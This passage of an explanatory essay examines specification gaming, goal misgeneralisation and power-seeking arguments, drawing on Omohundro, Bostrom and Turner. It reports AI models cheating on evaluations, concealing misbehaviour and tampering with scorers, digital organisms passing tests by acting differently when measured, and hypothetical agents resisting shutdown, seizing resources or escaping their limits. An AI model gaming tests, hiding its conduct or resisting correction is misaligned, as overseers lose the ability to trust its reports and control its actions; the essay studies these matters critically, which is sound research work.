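At first the criterion works well. The robot triples its power supply from 2 to 6 while people lose less than a fifth of the workshop. The true value peaks when the power supply reaches 7.1 and then falls, slowly at first. People lose 2 units of workshop as the robot gains its last 0.2 units of power, and the final result is worse than if the robot had done nothing. If Owen had stopped the trial at 6, he would have seen no sign of a problem, because the score and the true value had risen together until then.

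Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every feature missing from its score will be at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the robot could still reduce it to raise the score, so the state wouldn't be final.

In the example, the damage stops when the usable workshop reaches zero. Their main theorem is about features that can fall much further. For any level of true value, the robot will end up below it if a missing feature can fall far enough. This holds when any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad for people. That condition is usually met if each feature has diminishing returns or takes more and more resources to increase. It would fail if the limit were x + y ≤ 10 and people still valued the two equally. Giving up one unit of workshop would then add exactly one unit of power, so the true value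 would stay at 10 however the robot divided the total.

They also apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but score only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the total eventually falls below its starting level.

The robot in this model keeps improving one fixed score forever. Real optimisers often stop sooner, and their owners can change the score. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who found that optimising proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Omissions therefore often, but not always, matter at the levels of optimisation that researchers reach.

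### The paused game and the organisms under test

In 2013, a programmer had his program play Tetris on a simulated Nintendo console. It stacked the pieces badly, then pressed pause just before the next piece would have ended the game, and never resumed. The program had analysed a recording of a person playing, picked out values in the console's memory that tended to rise, and searched for button presses that would raise them. The end of the game would presumably have lowered some of these values, and pausing kept them where they were. Nobody had told the program not to lose, though people often describe it that way.

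In Super Mario Bros., the same program did little to avoid dying and made Mario jump into a pit at the start of a level. The programmer thought this might have been its best option, because its objectives didn't include the number of lives and dying set Mario back by only one screen. The program could avoid death properly only if it simulated events beyond the moment when Mario reappeared, because a shorter simulation left out the consequences of dying.

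The popular version of the Tetris story still describes a real problem with survival as a criterion. If Owen gave a program one point for every second without a "game over" message, the best strategy would be to pause the game, because continuing to play would risk a mistake.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' accounts of their own experiments, describes digital organisms that behaved differently when they were being tested. Ofria was studying self-copying programs which, like those in Avida, ran faster if they performed certain tasks. He wanted to know how they would cope with frequent mutations if they could not also evolve to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

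Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. They passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. He gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test, and if it passed, it could still run faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

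*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls this "playing dead", but the organisms needed no intention to deceive. Ofria wanted to remove every program that copied quickly. The test deleted only those that did so while it was measuring them, and mutation produced some that copied quickly only when the test wasn't running. As with Polyworld's cannibals, the fault lay in the rules the researcher had written.

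### When several behaviours earn the same score

The same collection includes an experiment whose goal was much closer to "learn". Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The answer changed at random in every generation, so evolution could not build it into the networks. Yet some of the best networks had hardly any connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by switching between eating and not eating. Learning would have earned just as high a score but required a more complicated network. When the researchers randomised the order, the shortcut stopped working.

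D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much models can differ despite such ties. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh examples of the kind used in training. To look for such models, they trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

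The 50 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary images gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two of the models gave different answers for half the images.

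A larger classifier, first trained on hundreds of millions of other images, did much better on every test, but its results still varied about 20 times as much on some altered images as on ordinary ones. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a system that looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test but differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

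These experiments also suggest a way to tell a tie from a wrong criterion. If the wrong solution had scored best in training, identically trained models should fail in the same way. When they fail in different ways, several solutions probably scored equally well.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

When several goals fit an agent's training equally well, the agent can learn the wrong one and skilfully pursue something its designers never wanted, whereas an image classifier that learns the wrong rule makes mistakes. Researchers call the agent's failure goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated it with small neural networks in simple video games.

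In CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same score. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

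*CoinRun* (2023) shows how a success rate can make this failure look like partial success. An agent trained in the same way collected the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent, included to show how often an agent would run into the coin by accident, collected it in 55.5%. The small difference could come from the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the way it learned. The researchers expect agents to favour goals that are simpler to recognise or that give more frequent feedback.

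Different parts of one agent can learn different goals when the criterion doesn't distinguish between them. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and away from the place with the highest estimate in all 114 trials.

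*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that pursued a means of survival at the expense of their task. An agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one monster but earned no points. Some agents trained in episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always nearby. The researchers then ran these agents for 200 steps. The agents kept collecting shields even after they had destroyed the monsters and shields were useless, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained in longer episodes. Training in episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, solved the problem.

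The tie in that experiment was not exact. The agents sometimes ate apples during training and received points for them, and they never received points for shields, so they had the experience they needed to learn the right goal, but it made too little difference to their scores. Langosco and colleagues found the same in a game where an agent earned points only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half of them.

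An agent can also create the unfamiliar conditions itself. Shah and colleagues trained agents to chop down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agents were unskilled, chopping faster always increased their reward, so the reward could not distinguish chopping as fast as possible from chopping at a sustainable rate. As soon as the agents became good at chopping, they destroyed most of the forests, and their reward stayed near zero for a long time before they learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers prevented regrowth after the last tree was gone, the forests never recovered.

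A robot trained to survive could go wrong in the same way. In Floreano and Mondada's arena, the charger was always under a lamp, so going to the light kept a robot running as well as going to the charger did. A robot that had learned to go to the light would run out of power if somebody moved the lamp. Its survival score would then be low, unlike in reward hacking, where the unwanted behaviour scores well. The formula for "survive" was already correct, so changing it would not help.

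### Do language models need an exact criterion?

One reply is that nobody has to write an exact formula for a language model, because it will fill in the gaps as a sensible person would. Its training data includes many uses of "survive", and if someone asks it to keep a game of Tetris going, it can infer that they don't want it to press pause. This reply has some merit, because an evolutionary algorithm has only the score to go on, whereas a language model can use the wording of a request and its knowledge of the world, or respond with a clarifying question.

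Earlier models sometimes got even simple requests wrong. Shah and colleagues prompted DeepMind's Gopher with ten conversations in which the model requested the values of two unknown letters before working out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but every example contained a question, so the examples fitted the rule "always ask first" just as well as the intended rule.

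Recent failures are harder to explain as misunderstandings. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes shortcuts that agents took in standard tests. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 came across the test's dataset in a web search and looked up the answer there. DeepSeek V3 was asked to reproduce a paper's results, but it failed to process one of the files and gave an answer it had hard-coded.

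In June 2026, cheating prevented METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, from reliably estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

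METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate for the same model therefore varied by a factor of more than 20, depending on what counted as success. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

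Misunderstanding the tasks probably wasn't why the model cheated. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment and reports that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour. OpenAI had also told METR of attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Concealment is hard to explain if a model thinks it is doing what people asked, although it doesn't prove that the model knows what they want. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) reported that OpenAI agents that joined an attack on another company most often did so to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it.

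A language model can understand what people mean and still do something else. Developers often train models on programming tasks that a computer marks by running tests. If a model passes the tests without solving the problem, training can reinforce that too, however well the model understands what the programmer wanted. METR's findings show that a capable language model can still exploit gaps in a criterion, though they don't show that this kind of training is why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

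The findings don't refute the reply entirely. The model had an 11.3-hour horizon even with all cheating counted as failure, so it completed many long tasks legitimately. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. If so, models respond to what people ask for, and clearer instructions may help. But somebody then has to choose the wording carefully, which is much of the work that, according to the reply, people could avoid.

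Developers can also penalise cheating when they detect it, but this may have the same flaw as Ofria's test, because a model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating unnoticed. METR therefore finds some reassurance in how open the misbehaviour was, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

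Understanding people is also not enough when they disagree about what a goal as broad as "survive" means. A model can work out that Ruth doesn't want the game paused, because hardly anyone who asked for a game of Tetris would want that. But Ruth and Owen disagree about whether a robot survives when somebody copies its program into a new body, and about how much risk now is worth a longer life later. A model could ask them, which a fitness function can't do, but the word "survive" doesn't settle either question until they agree on an answer.

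## Why would an agent told to survive or learn gather resources?

Floreano and Mondada's robot recharged without being told to, because a charged battery gave it more time to score. By the same logic, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expect far more capable agents with almost any goal to protect themselves and gather energy, money and computing power. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies drives and argues that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

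### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, Omohundro (2009) builds the argument around a chess-playing robot. He assumes the robot has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it. How engineers built the robot doesn't matter, as long as it is powerful enough.

The robot can change itself. A faster search algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve its own software. But a careless edit might alter its goal, which would make it play worse in every later game. The robot therefore has reason to study its own design and state exactly what it is trying to achieve before it changes anything.

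Omohundro argues that the robot would state its goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. It would then choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. He bases this on a theorem in economics showing that an agent that behaves in any other way can lose resources for nothing in return. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Chicago, the traveller will pay to go to New York, pay again to go to Memphis, and pay a third time to return to Chicago. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so a robot that inspects its own code has a reason to remove them before anyone exploits them.

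A chess-playing robot has reason to protect its utility function, because it would play less chess if it had a different goal. It also has reason to stop anybody from switching it off, since it would then play no chess at all. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It would also benefit from storing its data in several places, sending copies of itself far apart, and claiming new resources before anybody else did. Harming people wouldn't lower its score, because its utility function counts only chess.

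Omohundro grants some exceptions. A robot might delete part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of memory and almost never mattered. It might also add a desire for revenge and show its rivals the new code, if this would deter them from attacking.

### Bostrom's version

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) starts from the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, we can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence, but we may still be able to predict its means. Bostrom lists five that would help with a wide range of goals and situations: staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, reasoning better, having better technology and having more resources. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people file tax returns because it helps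 with their other goals, without feeling any urge to do so.

Each of the five applies only under certain conditions. Staying in operation helps only if the agent's goal extends into the future and the agent could still help achieve it. Resources are worth gathering only if the agent has the technology to use them and can get them without too much effort. An agent that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything within reach may have nothing left to gather.

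Information is useless to an agent if it wouldn't change any of the agent's decisions. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. The goal "survive" may therefore not lead to intelligence. If a robot's safest strategy is to stay on its charger, it needs very little intelligence, and a large neural network would only drain the battery.

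### What the argument takes for granted

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh consider it almost certain that an AI of ordinary design *could* develop the drives Omohundro describes. Whether it very probably *would* depends on further assumptions, mostly about the utility function. The theorem shows that an inconsistent agent can lose resources, but many inconsistent agents lose little in practice. People fall for extended warranties, for example, but they don't repeat the same losing trades until they are bankrupt. An agent that cared about many things might also think it dangerous to put them all into one formula, because anything it forgot to include would then count for nothing.

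Armstrong and colleagues also test the supposed drives against human behaviour. Many people make no effort to reason better, and many reject high-powered careers. A commenter on their article replied that this is weak evidence, because if rationality is only a means, we should expect people to give some of it up for pleasure. The commenter seems right about pleasure, but the reply also implies that other goals can outweigh the supposed drives, so the drives needn't dominate an agent's behaviour.

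Part of this dispute disappears when an engineer supplies the fitness criterion. If Ruth builds a planner that maximises its probability of survival, she has written its utility function herself, so no theorem is needed to show that it has one. A trained agent, however, may not pursue the score used to train it. The argument applies to an agent that works out the consequences of its actions and compares them by that score.

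Philosophers have since questioned how much the argument establishes. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly chosen desires favour options that leave less to chance. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that agents with several goals don't always pursue one goal at the expense of the others.

### When the means becomes the end

Survival is useful to the chess robot only as long as it leads to more chess. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may destroy itself so that the other can take over. A robot whose goal is its own survival would never have a reason to do that.

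The table shows how Bostrom's five means relate to the two broad goals.

| Means | For "survive" | For "learn" |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The final goal | Useful while there is more to learn |
| Keeping the same goal | Useful, unless another goal would keep the agent running longer | Useful, since an agent with another goal might stop learning |
| Better reasoning and more knowledge | Useful when they reduce risk | Knowledge is the final goal, and better reasoning helps to gain it |
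| Better technology | Useful for repairs and defences | Useful for instruments |
| More resources | Useful as reserves | Useful for experiments |

Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system, but he expects a defeated system to accept changes to its goals if the alternative is destruction. The chess robot would accept such changes only as a last resort, but a robot told to survive should accept them readily. Bostrom suggests that for software that can easily change bodies and copy itself, keeping the same goals over time could be a key part of survival. If Ruth defines survival that way, a robot that accepts a new goal has not survived.

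### Another reserve always helps

Unlike a chess game, which can be won, survival can't be made certain as long as anything could go wrong. Its probability can rise towards 1 but stays below it, which leaves room for improvement. Suppose Ruth's robot has to last for a year and has a 1% risk of failing. Each reserve it acquires, such as a spare battery or motor, halves the remaining risk. The last column adds a penalty for each reserve equal to 0.1 percentage points of risk.

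| Reserves | Risk of failure | Fall in risk from the latest reserve (percentage points) | Risk plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25 | 0.45% |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.125 | 0.425% |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.0625 | 0.4625% |
| 5 | 0.0313% | 0.0313 | 0.5313% |

If the score is the survival probability alone, the robot never stops gathering reserves. After 20 reserves its risk is about one in 100 million, and the twenty-first still halves it. If the score also subtracts 0.1 percentage points for each reserve, the robot stops after three, because the fourth would reduce the risk by only 0.0625 percentage points.

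A real program might also stop gathering reserves because of a rounding error. If it stored the survival probability as an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number, the computer would round it to 1 after 48 reserves, and further reserves would appear worthless. A program that stored the risk of failure instead would keep gathering reserves past that point.

The danger of gathering can deter a robot even if the designer adds no penalty. If fetching each reserve carries a 0.3% risk to the robot's survival, the robot should fetch one and stop, since the second would save only 0.25 percentage points. A survival criterion therefore restrains the robot when gathering endangers the robot itself, but not when it endangers only others.

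Lowering the penalty for gathering each reserve makes an agent gather more, and the increase is larger when the benefit of each extra reserve shrinks slowly. If the penalty falls from 0.1 points to 0.001, the robot in the table stops after nine reserves instead of three. Suppose instead that n reserves divide the original risk by n + 1, so that the first halves it but the second only brings it down to a third. The robot would then stop after two reserves at the higher penalty and after 31 at the lower one.

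Bostrom expects a sufficiently advanced agent to need very little effort to gather resources. It could build and launch one space probe that copies itself, and the probe and its copies would go on collecting material. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use the material to build defences around that region, or computers to plan how to use it. He therefore thinks such an agent might keep adding safeguards indefinitely, even if each one added much less protection than the last.

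An agent that discounts the future may still gather resources. Bostrom points out that a probe launched in 100 million years has a tiny present value, but discounting also shrinks the present value of the resources the launch would use. Discounting discourages building a reserve only when the agent must spend resources on it long before benefiting from it. Even then, an agent that won't build the reserve today may plan to build it closer to when it will be needed.

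The choice of formula can make gathering even more important. Under the "never die" criterion, the robot scores zero if it faces a fixed risk of death at each step, however small, but scores above zero if that risk halves at every step. Suppose it can halve its risk only by building another reserve at each step. If it ever stops, even after the millionth reserve, its score is zero. The robot therefore has to keep gathering to get any score above zero, not just to slightly improve a good one.

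### The broom that would not stop

Even a goal that can be completed can cause the same problem. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagines that Mickey writes a program that searches for the action with the highest expected score. The task looks modest because the score depends on whether the cauldron is full, so extra buckets earn nothing.

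But the broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the probability at 99.9% and has resources to spare, it will keep fetching water to raise the probability a little further, in case there is a leak or "full" means that the water has to stand slightly above the brim. It also has a reason to stop Mickey from switching it off, since being off would lower the chance of success. Soares traces the trouble to two separate choices: leaving out everything else that Mickey cares about, and maximising the expected score.

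Bostrom makes the same point with an agent that has to produce exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, test whether each one meets the specification, and gather more resources for further tests. It would stop only when some other action had a higher expected utility, so it would never stop if checking had no downside and it wanted nothing else.

The broom and the paperclip maker have finished their tasks and keep working only because they aren't certain of it. A perfectly reliable gauge would let them stop, at least if the cauldron didn't have to stay full. It wouldn't let a robot told to survive stop, because the robot's main problem is what may happen tomorrow. Even if Ruth proved to it that it was alive and that every part was working, another reserve would still reduce its risk. "Survive" is therefore the hardest of the three goals to complete, although it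 sounds no more ambitious than filling a cauldron.

No real program can evaluate every action, so Soares's program searches for a limited time and then picks one with a relatively high score. With a weak search, the broom might therefore stop after one bucket. Mickey would then be relying on the broom's lack of ability, and a faster computer could bring the flood back. Penalty terms and limits on effort are more deliberate ways to make an agent stop.

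### How much is there to learn?

"Learn" looks safer in this respect, at least if the criterion is information gain. Suppose a robot's charger is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms. Its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. For hypotheses with unequal probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

U = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The expected information gain from an observation equals the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty afterwards. Call the initial uncertainty U₀, and the average uncertainty after one, two and finally n observations U₁, U₂ and Uₙ. The total expected gain is then

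(U₀ − U₁) + (U₁ − U₂) + … + (Uₙ₋₁ − Uₙ) = U₀ − Uₙ.

The middle terms cancel. For a discrete set of hypotheses, Uₙ cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed U₀. The robot can open the doors one at a time or ask three questions that each halve the number of rooms, but it can't expect to gain more than 3 bits by any method.

This is a limit on the average, and a single robot can exceed it. If Owen's robot is 99% sure that the charger is in the workshop, its initial uncertainty about this is only 0.08 bits. If it then discovers that the charger is somewhere else, it gains 6.6 bits.

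The limit also depends on which hypotheses the designer allows. The coin of unknown bias had no limit, but if the robot assumes that the chance of heads is a multiple of 10%, from 0% to 100%, there are only 11 possibilities, and the limit is log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Agents modelled on AIXI consider infinitely many programs, so their uncertainty can be infinite.

Even when an agent has little left to learn, it may need many resources to learn it. Suppose the robot has looked into six of the eight rooms without finding the charger, and the last two are locked. It has 1 bit left to gain. If its score counts only information, it has a reason to break down a door, and to acquire a drill if the door is steel. A robot that studied physics might need a particle accelerator to decide between its last two theories, and with the same kind of score it would have a reason to build one even for a hundredth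 of a bit.

Noise can also stop an agent from ever reaching the ceiling. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and the robot's sensor is right 90% of the time. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits after one reading, then 0.26, 0.14 and 0.08 after the next three. Each reading removes roughly half the remaining uncertainty, much as each reserve removed half the risk. Without a penalty for taking readings, this robot would continue forever, like the agent that keeps testing its paperclips. A ceiling gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent can reach it, or if the penalty for continuing outweighs the last improvements.

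The two goals lead agents to treat danger differently, though. Suppose the last door is wired so that opening it has a 99% chance of destroying the robot before it sees anything. If there are 5 bits to gain safely elsewhere, a robot told to learn should gain those first. Once it has them, staying alive is worth nothing to it, while a 1% chance of learning 1 bit is worth 0.01 bits, so it should open the door. A robot told to survive would leave the door shut. An agent told to learn therefore protects itself while there is plenty left to find out, and becomes reckless when there isn't.

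### Measuring how many options an agent has

If resources and survival are useful for so many goals, an engineer could reward usefulness itself. Empowerment is a measure meant to capture this. It is the amount, in bits, that an agent's choices can affect its future from its current situation. When every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot in a corridor that can end up at either end has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A robot at a junction with four ways out has 2 bits. A robot that is dead or has jammed wheels has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is 0.

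When results are partly random, empowerment counts only what the agent can influence. The screen that shows fair coin flips gives the robot no empowerment, because nothing the robot does affects the flips.

Materials increase empowerment because the agent can use them in different ways. A robot with one block can leave it on a shelf or keep it, and these two options give 1 bit. With three identical blocks it can leave none, one, two or three, which gives 2 bits, and with seven it has 3 bits. Each extra bit requires about twice as many blocks, but there is no ceiling, so a robot with no penalty term would always gain something by collecting more, as with "survive".

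*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) finds a link between empowerment and learning in an idealised agent related to AIXI. It argues that an agent can seek power for its own sake, out of a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, and not only as a means to an external reward. The argument is mainly conceptual and assumes unlimited computing power.

### Shelters, tools and zombies

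Until recently, researchers had demonstrated empowerment mostly in small, simple environments, because it is hard to calculate. The agent has to know what it could achieve from every situation it might reach. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate it by training an agent to perform many different skills from wherever it happens to be. They define the empowerment of a state s as

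E(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | s).

Here Z is the skill the agent chooses, S₊ is a state it later reaches, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much an observer could learn about the skill by seeing that state. The maximum is over the ways the agent could carry out its skills. If all the skills lead to the same state, the observer learns nothing and E is 0.

Ji and colleagues train a classifier to serve as the observer. The better it recognises skills from their results, the higher the estimated empowerment of the starting point. A second policy, trained with this estimate as its reward, learns to go to places from which many skills are possible. In each training episode, the agent follows the second policy for a while, then tries a skill. Because the skills and the classifier are imperfect, the method estimates a lower bound on the true empowerment.

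The researchers tested the agent in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which a character collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. The agent got no reward for the game's 22 achievements, but after a billion steps of training it unlocked seven or eight of them per run. The best earlier method with only intrinsic rewards, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training.

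The agent gathered wood, saplings and other materials, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training it learned to build a kind of house out of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appeared. It also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons, which Ji and colleagues explain by noting that a dead agent controls nothing, so its empowerment is zero.

The agent's behaviour fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's predictions well. It built a shelter and stayed alive without being rewarded for either, in a much richer environment than a small grid. But this supports the predictions less than it seems to, because Bostrom's thesis is about agents with many different final goals, and empowerment is hardly a typical one. It rewards an agent for having options, which is close to directly rewarding the means Bostrom lists. The experiment shows that an agent in Crafter needs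 materials and has to stay alive if it wants options, but not that an agent with some other goal would want options.

In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, the list of items it carries. If they had included health, hunger and thirst, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to control those precisely, for example through a skill that lowered its own health. The restriction is sensible, but it makes materials part of the criterion, so the agent has an obvious reason to gather them. Even the house might partly be a by-product, because placing a plant or a table also changes the inventory. The fighting and dodging are better evidence, since avoiding a zombie doesn't add anything to the inventory.

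Another of their experiments shows how much this choice matters. A simulated ant shared an arena with a ball. When the researchers measured empowerment over everything, including the ant's joints and position, the ant went to the middle of the arena, where it had room to move in every direction. When they counted only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and learned to kick it about. The ant didn't gather resources in either case, because the arena contained none.

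The paper's most direct test of "survive" is a comparison with an agent that received one point for every step it stayed alive. Ji and colleagues report that this agent learned only survival skills, not the more complex crafting. The main text gives no figures for this comparison. Its examples of houses and tools come from one training run each, with more in an appendix. The estimate of seven or eight achievements is firmer because it comes from five training runs and 128 random worlds.

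The agent had a final goal that lasted into the future and was surrounded by materials, yet it made little from them. The comparison may still not count against the claim that an agent told to survive will gather resources, because Bostrom predicts gathering only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If dodging zombies already kept the agent alive, crafting may have been a waste of time. Without knowing how long each agent lived, it is hard to say whether the tools and houses made any difference.

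The agent may also have failed to discover what it could do. Making a tool in Crafter takes a series of steps, beginning with collecting wood, and none of the early steps makes the agent safer. An agent that learns by trial and error has to complete the series by accident and live noticeably longer as a result before the reward can reinforce the behaviour. Omohundro's robot can work out in advance what a tool would be good for. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents that plan, though it is better evidence about how a reward for staying alive shapes agents that don't plan.

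Designers who want an agent to gather resources can avoid this uncertainty by including the resource in the fitness criterion. In *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026), an agent runs in a network of simulated computer systems and has to discover how to operate within and beyond its initial limits. It is selected for how much permanent storage it has, because storage can hold copies of the agent and so help it survive in the long run. Storage is a proxy for survival, so the agent would still be rewarded for gaining more even if its copies were already safe.

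## What do the theorems on power-seeking prove?

Omohundro and Bostrom reason from examples such as the chess robot. Other researchers have tried to prove that, for many different goals, an agent would stay in operation and gather resources. Most of their theorems are about agents whose goals are unknown, so they apply less directly to an agent that maximises "survive" than to one that has learned an unknown goal from a vague criterion.

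### Three rooms and an off switch

Suppose Ruth's robot chooses once between two actions. The first switches it off for good. The second takes it into a corridor, from which it can enter the workshop, the kitchen or the storeroom and must then stay there for ever. Nobody knows the robot's reward function, so Owen draws a random reward for each of the four end states, independently and from the same distribution. The robot goes wherever the reward is highest. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the robot stays on in three cases out of four.

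*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version that doesn't depend on a particular distribution. It compares each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to different states. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. Being off gets the 4 in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18.

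For any reward function that makes switching off the robot's best choice, exchanging the rewards for "off" and "workshop" makes staying on best instead. This exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so staying on is best for at least as many permutations as switching off. The proof also works in larger environments if the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after the other, with some of the states swapped.

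This proves that there is a majority but not how large it is. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the majority grows with the number of different swaps that work. Owen can swap "off" with any of the three rooms, so at least three times as many permutations favour staying on as favour switching off.

The original theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and an optimal policy, which is one that no other policy can beat. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over infinite time, so rewards along the way don't count. The majority shrinks if the robot is impatient. If the corridor has a random reward of its own and all the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that the robot stays on is 1/2 + γ/4, where γ is the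 discount factor. That is 50% when γ is 0, 62.5% when it is 0.5, and almost 75% when it is 0.99.

### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, they calculate the best total reward the agent could obtain from there under each possible reward function R, and take the average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

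Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can achieve from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step.

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, because it gets one random reward with no choice. A robot in the corridor can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. With nine rooms its power would be 0.9, and with 99 rooms 0.99. Each extra room raises power, but by less than the one before. Empowerment, which measures options in bits, would rise by about 3.5 bits between nine rooms and 99.

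The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. Yet the second action is better for two-thirds of randomly drawn rewards, because going through the more powerful state would be a detour.

They also consider agents that don't know their environment. Their example has five possible end states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With evenly spread rewards, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and has an effective power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy end states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Learning is therefore one way to gain power, even if the agent gets no reward for learning.

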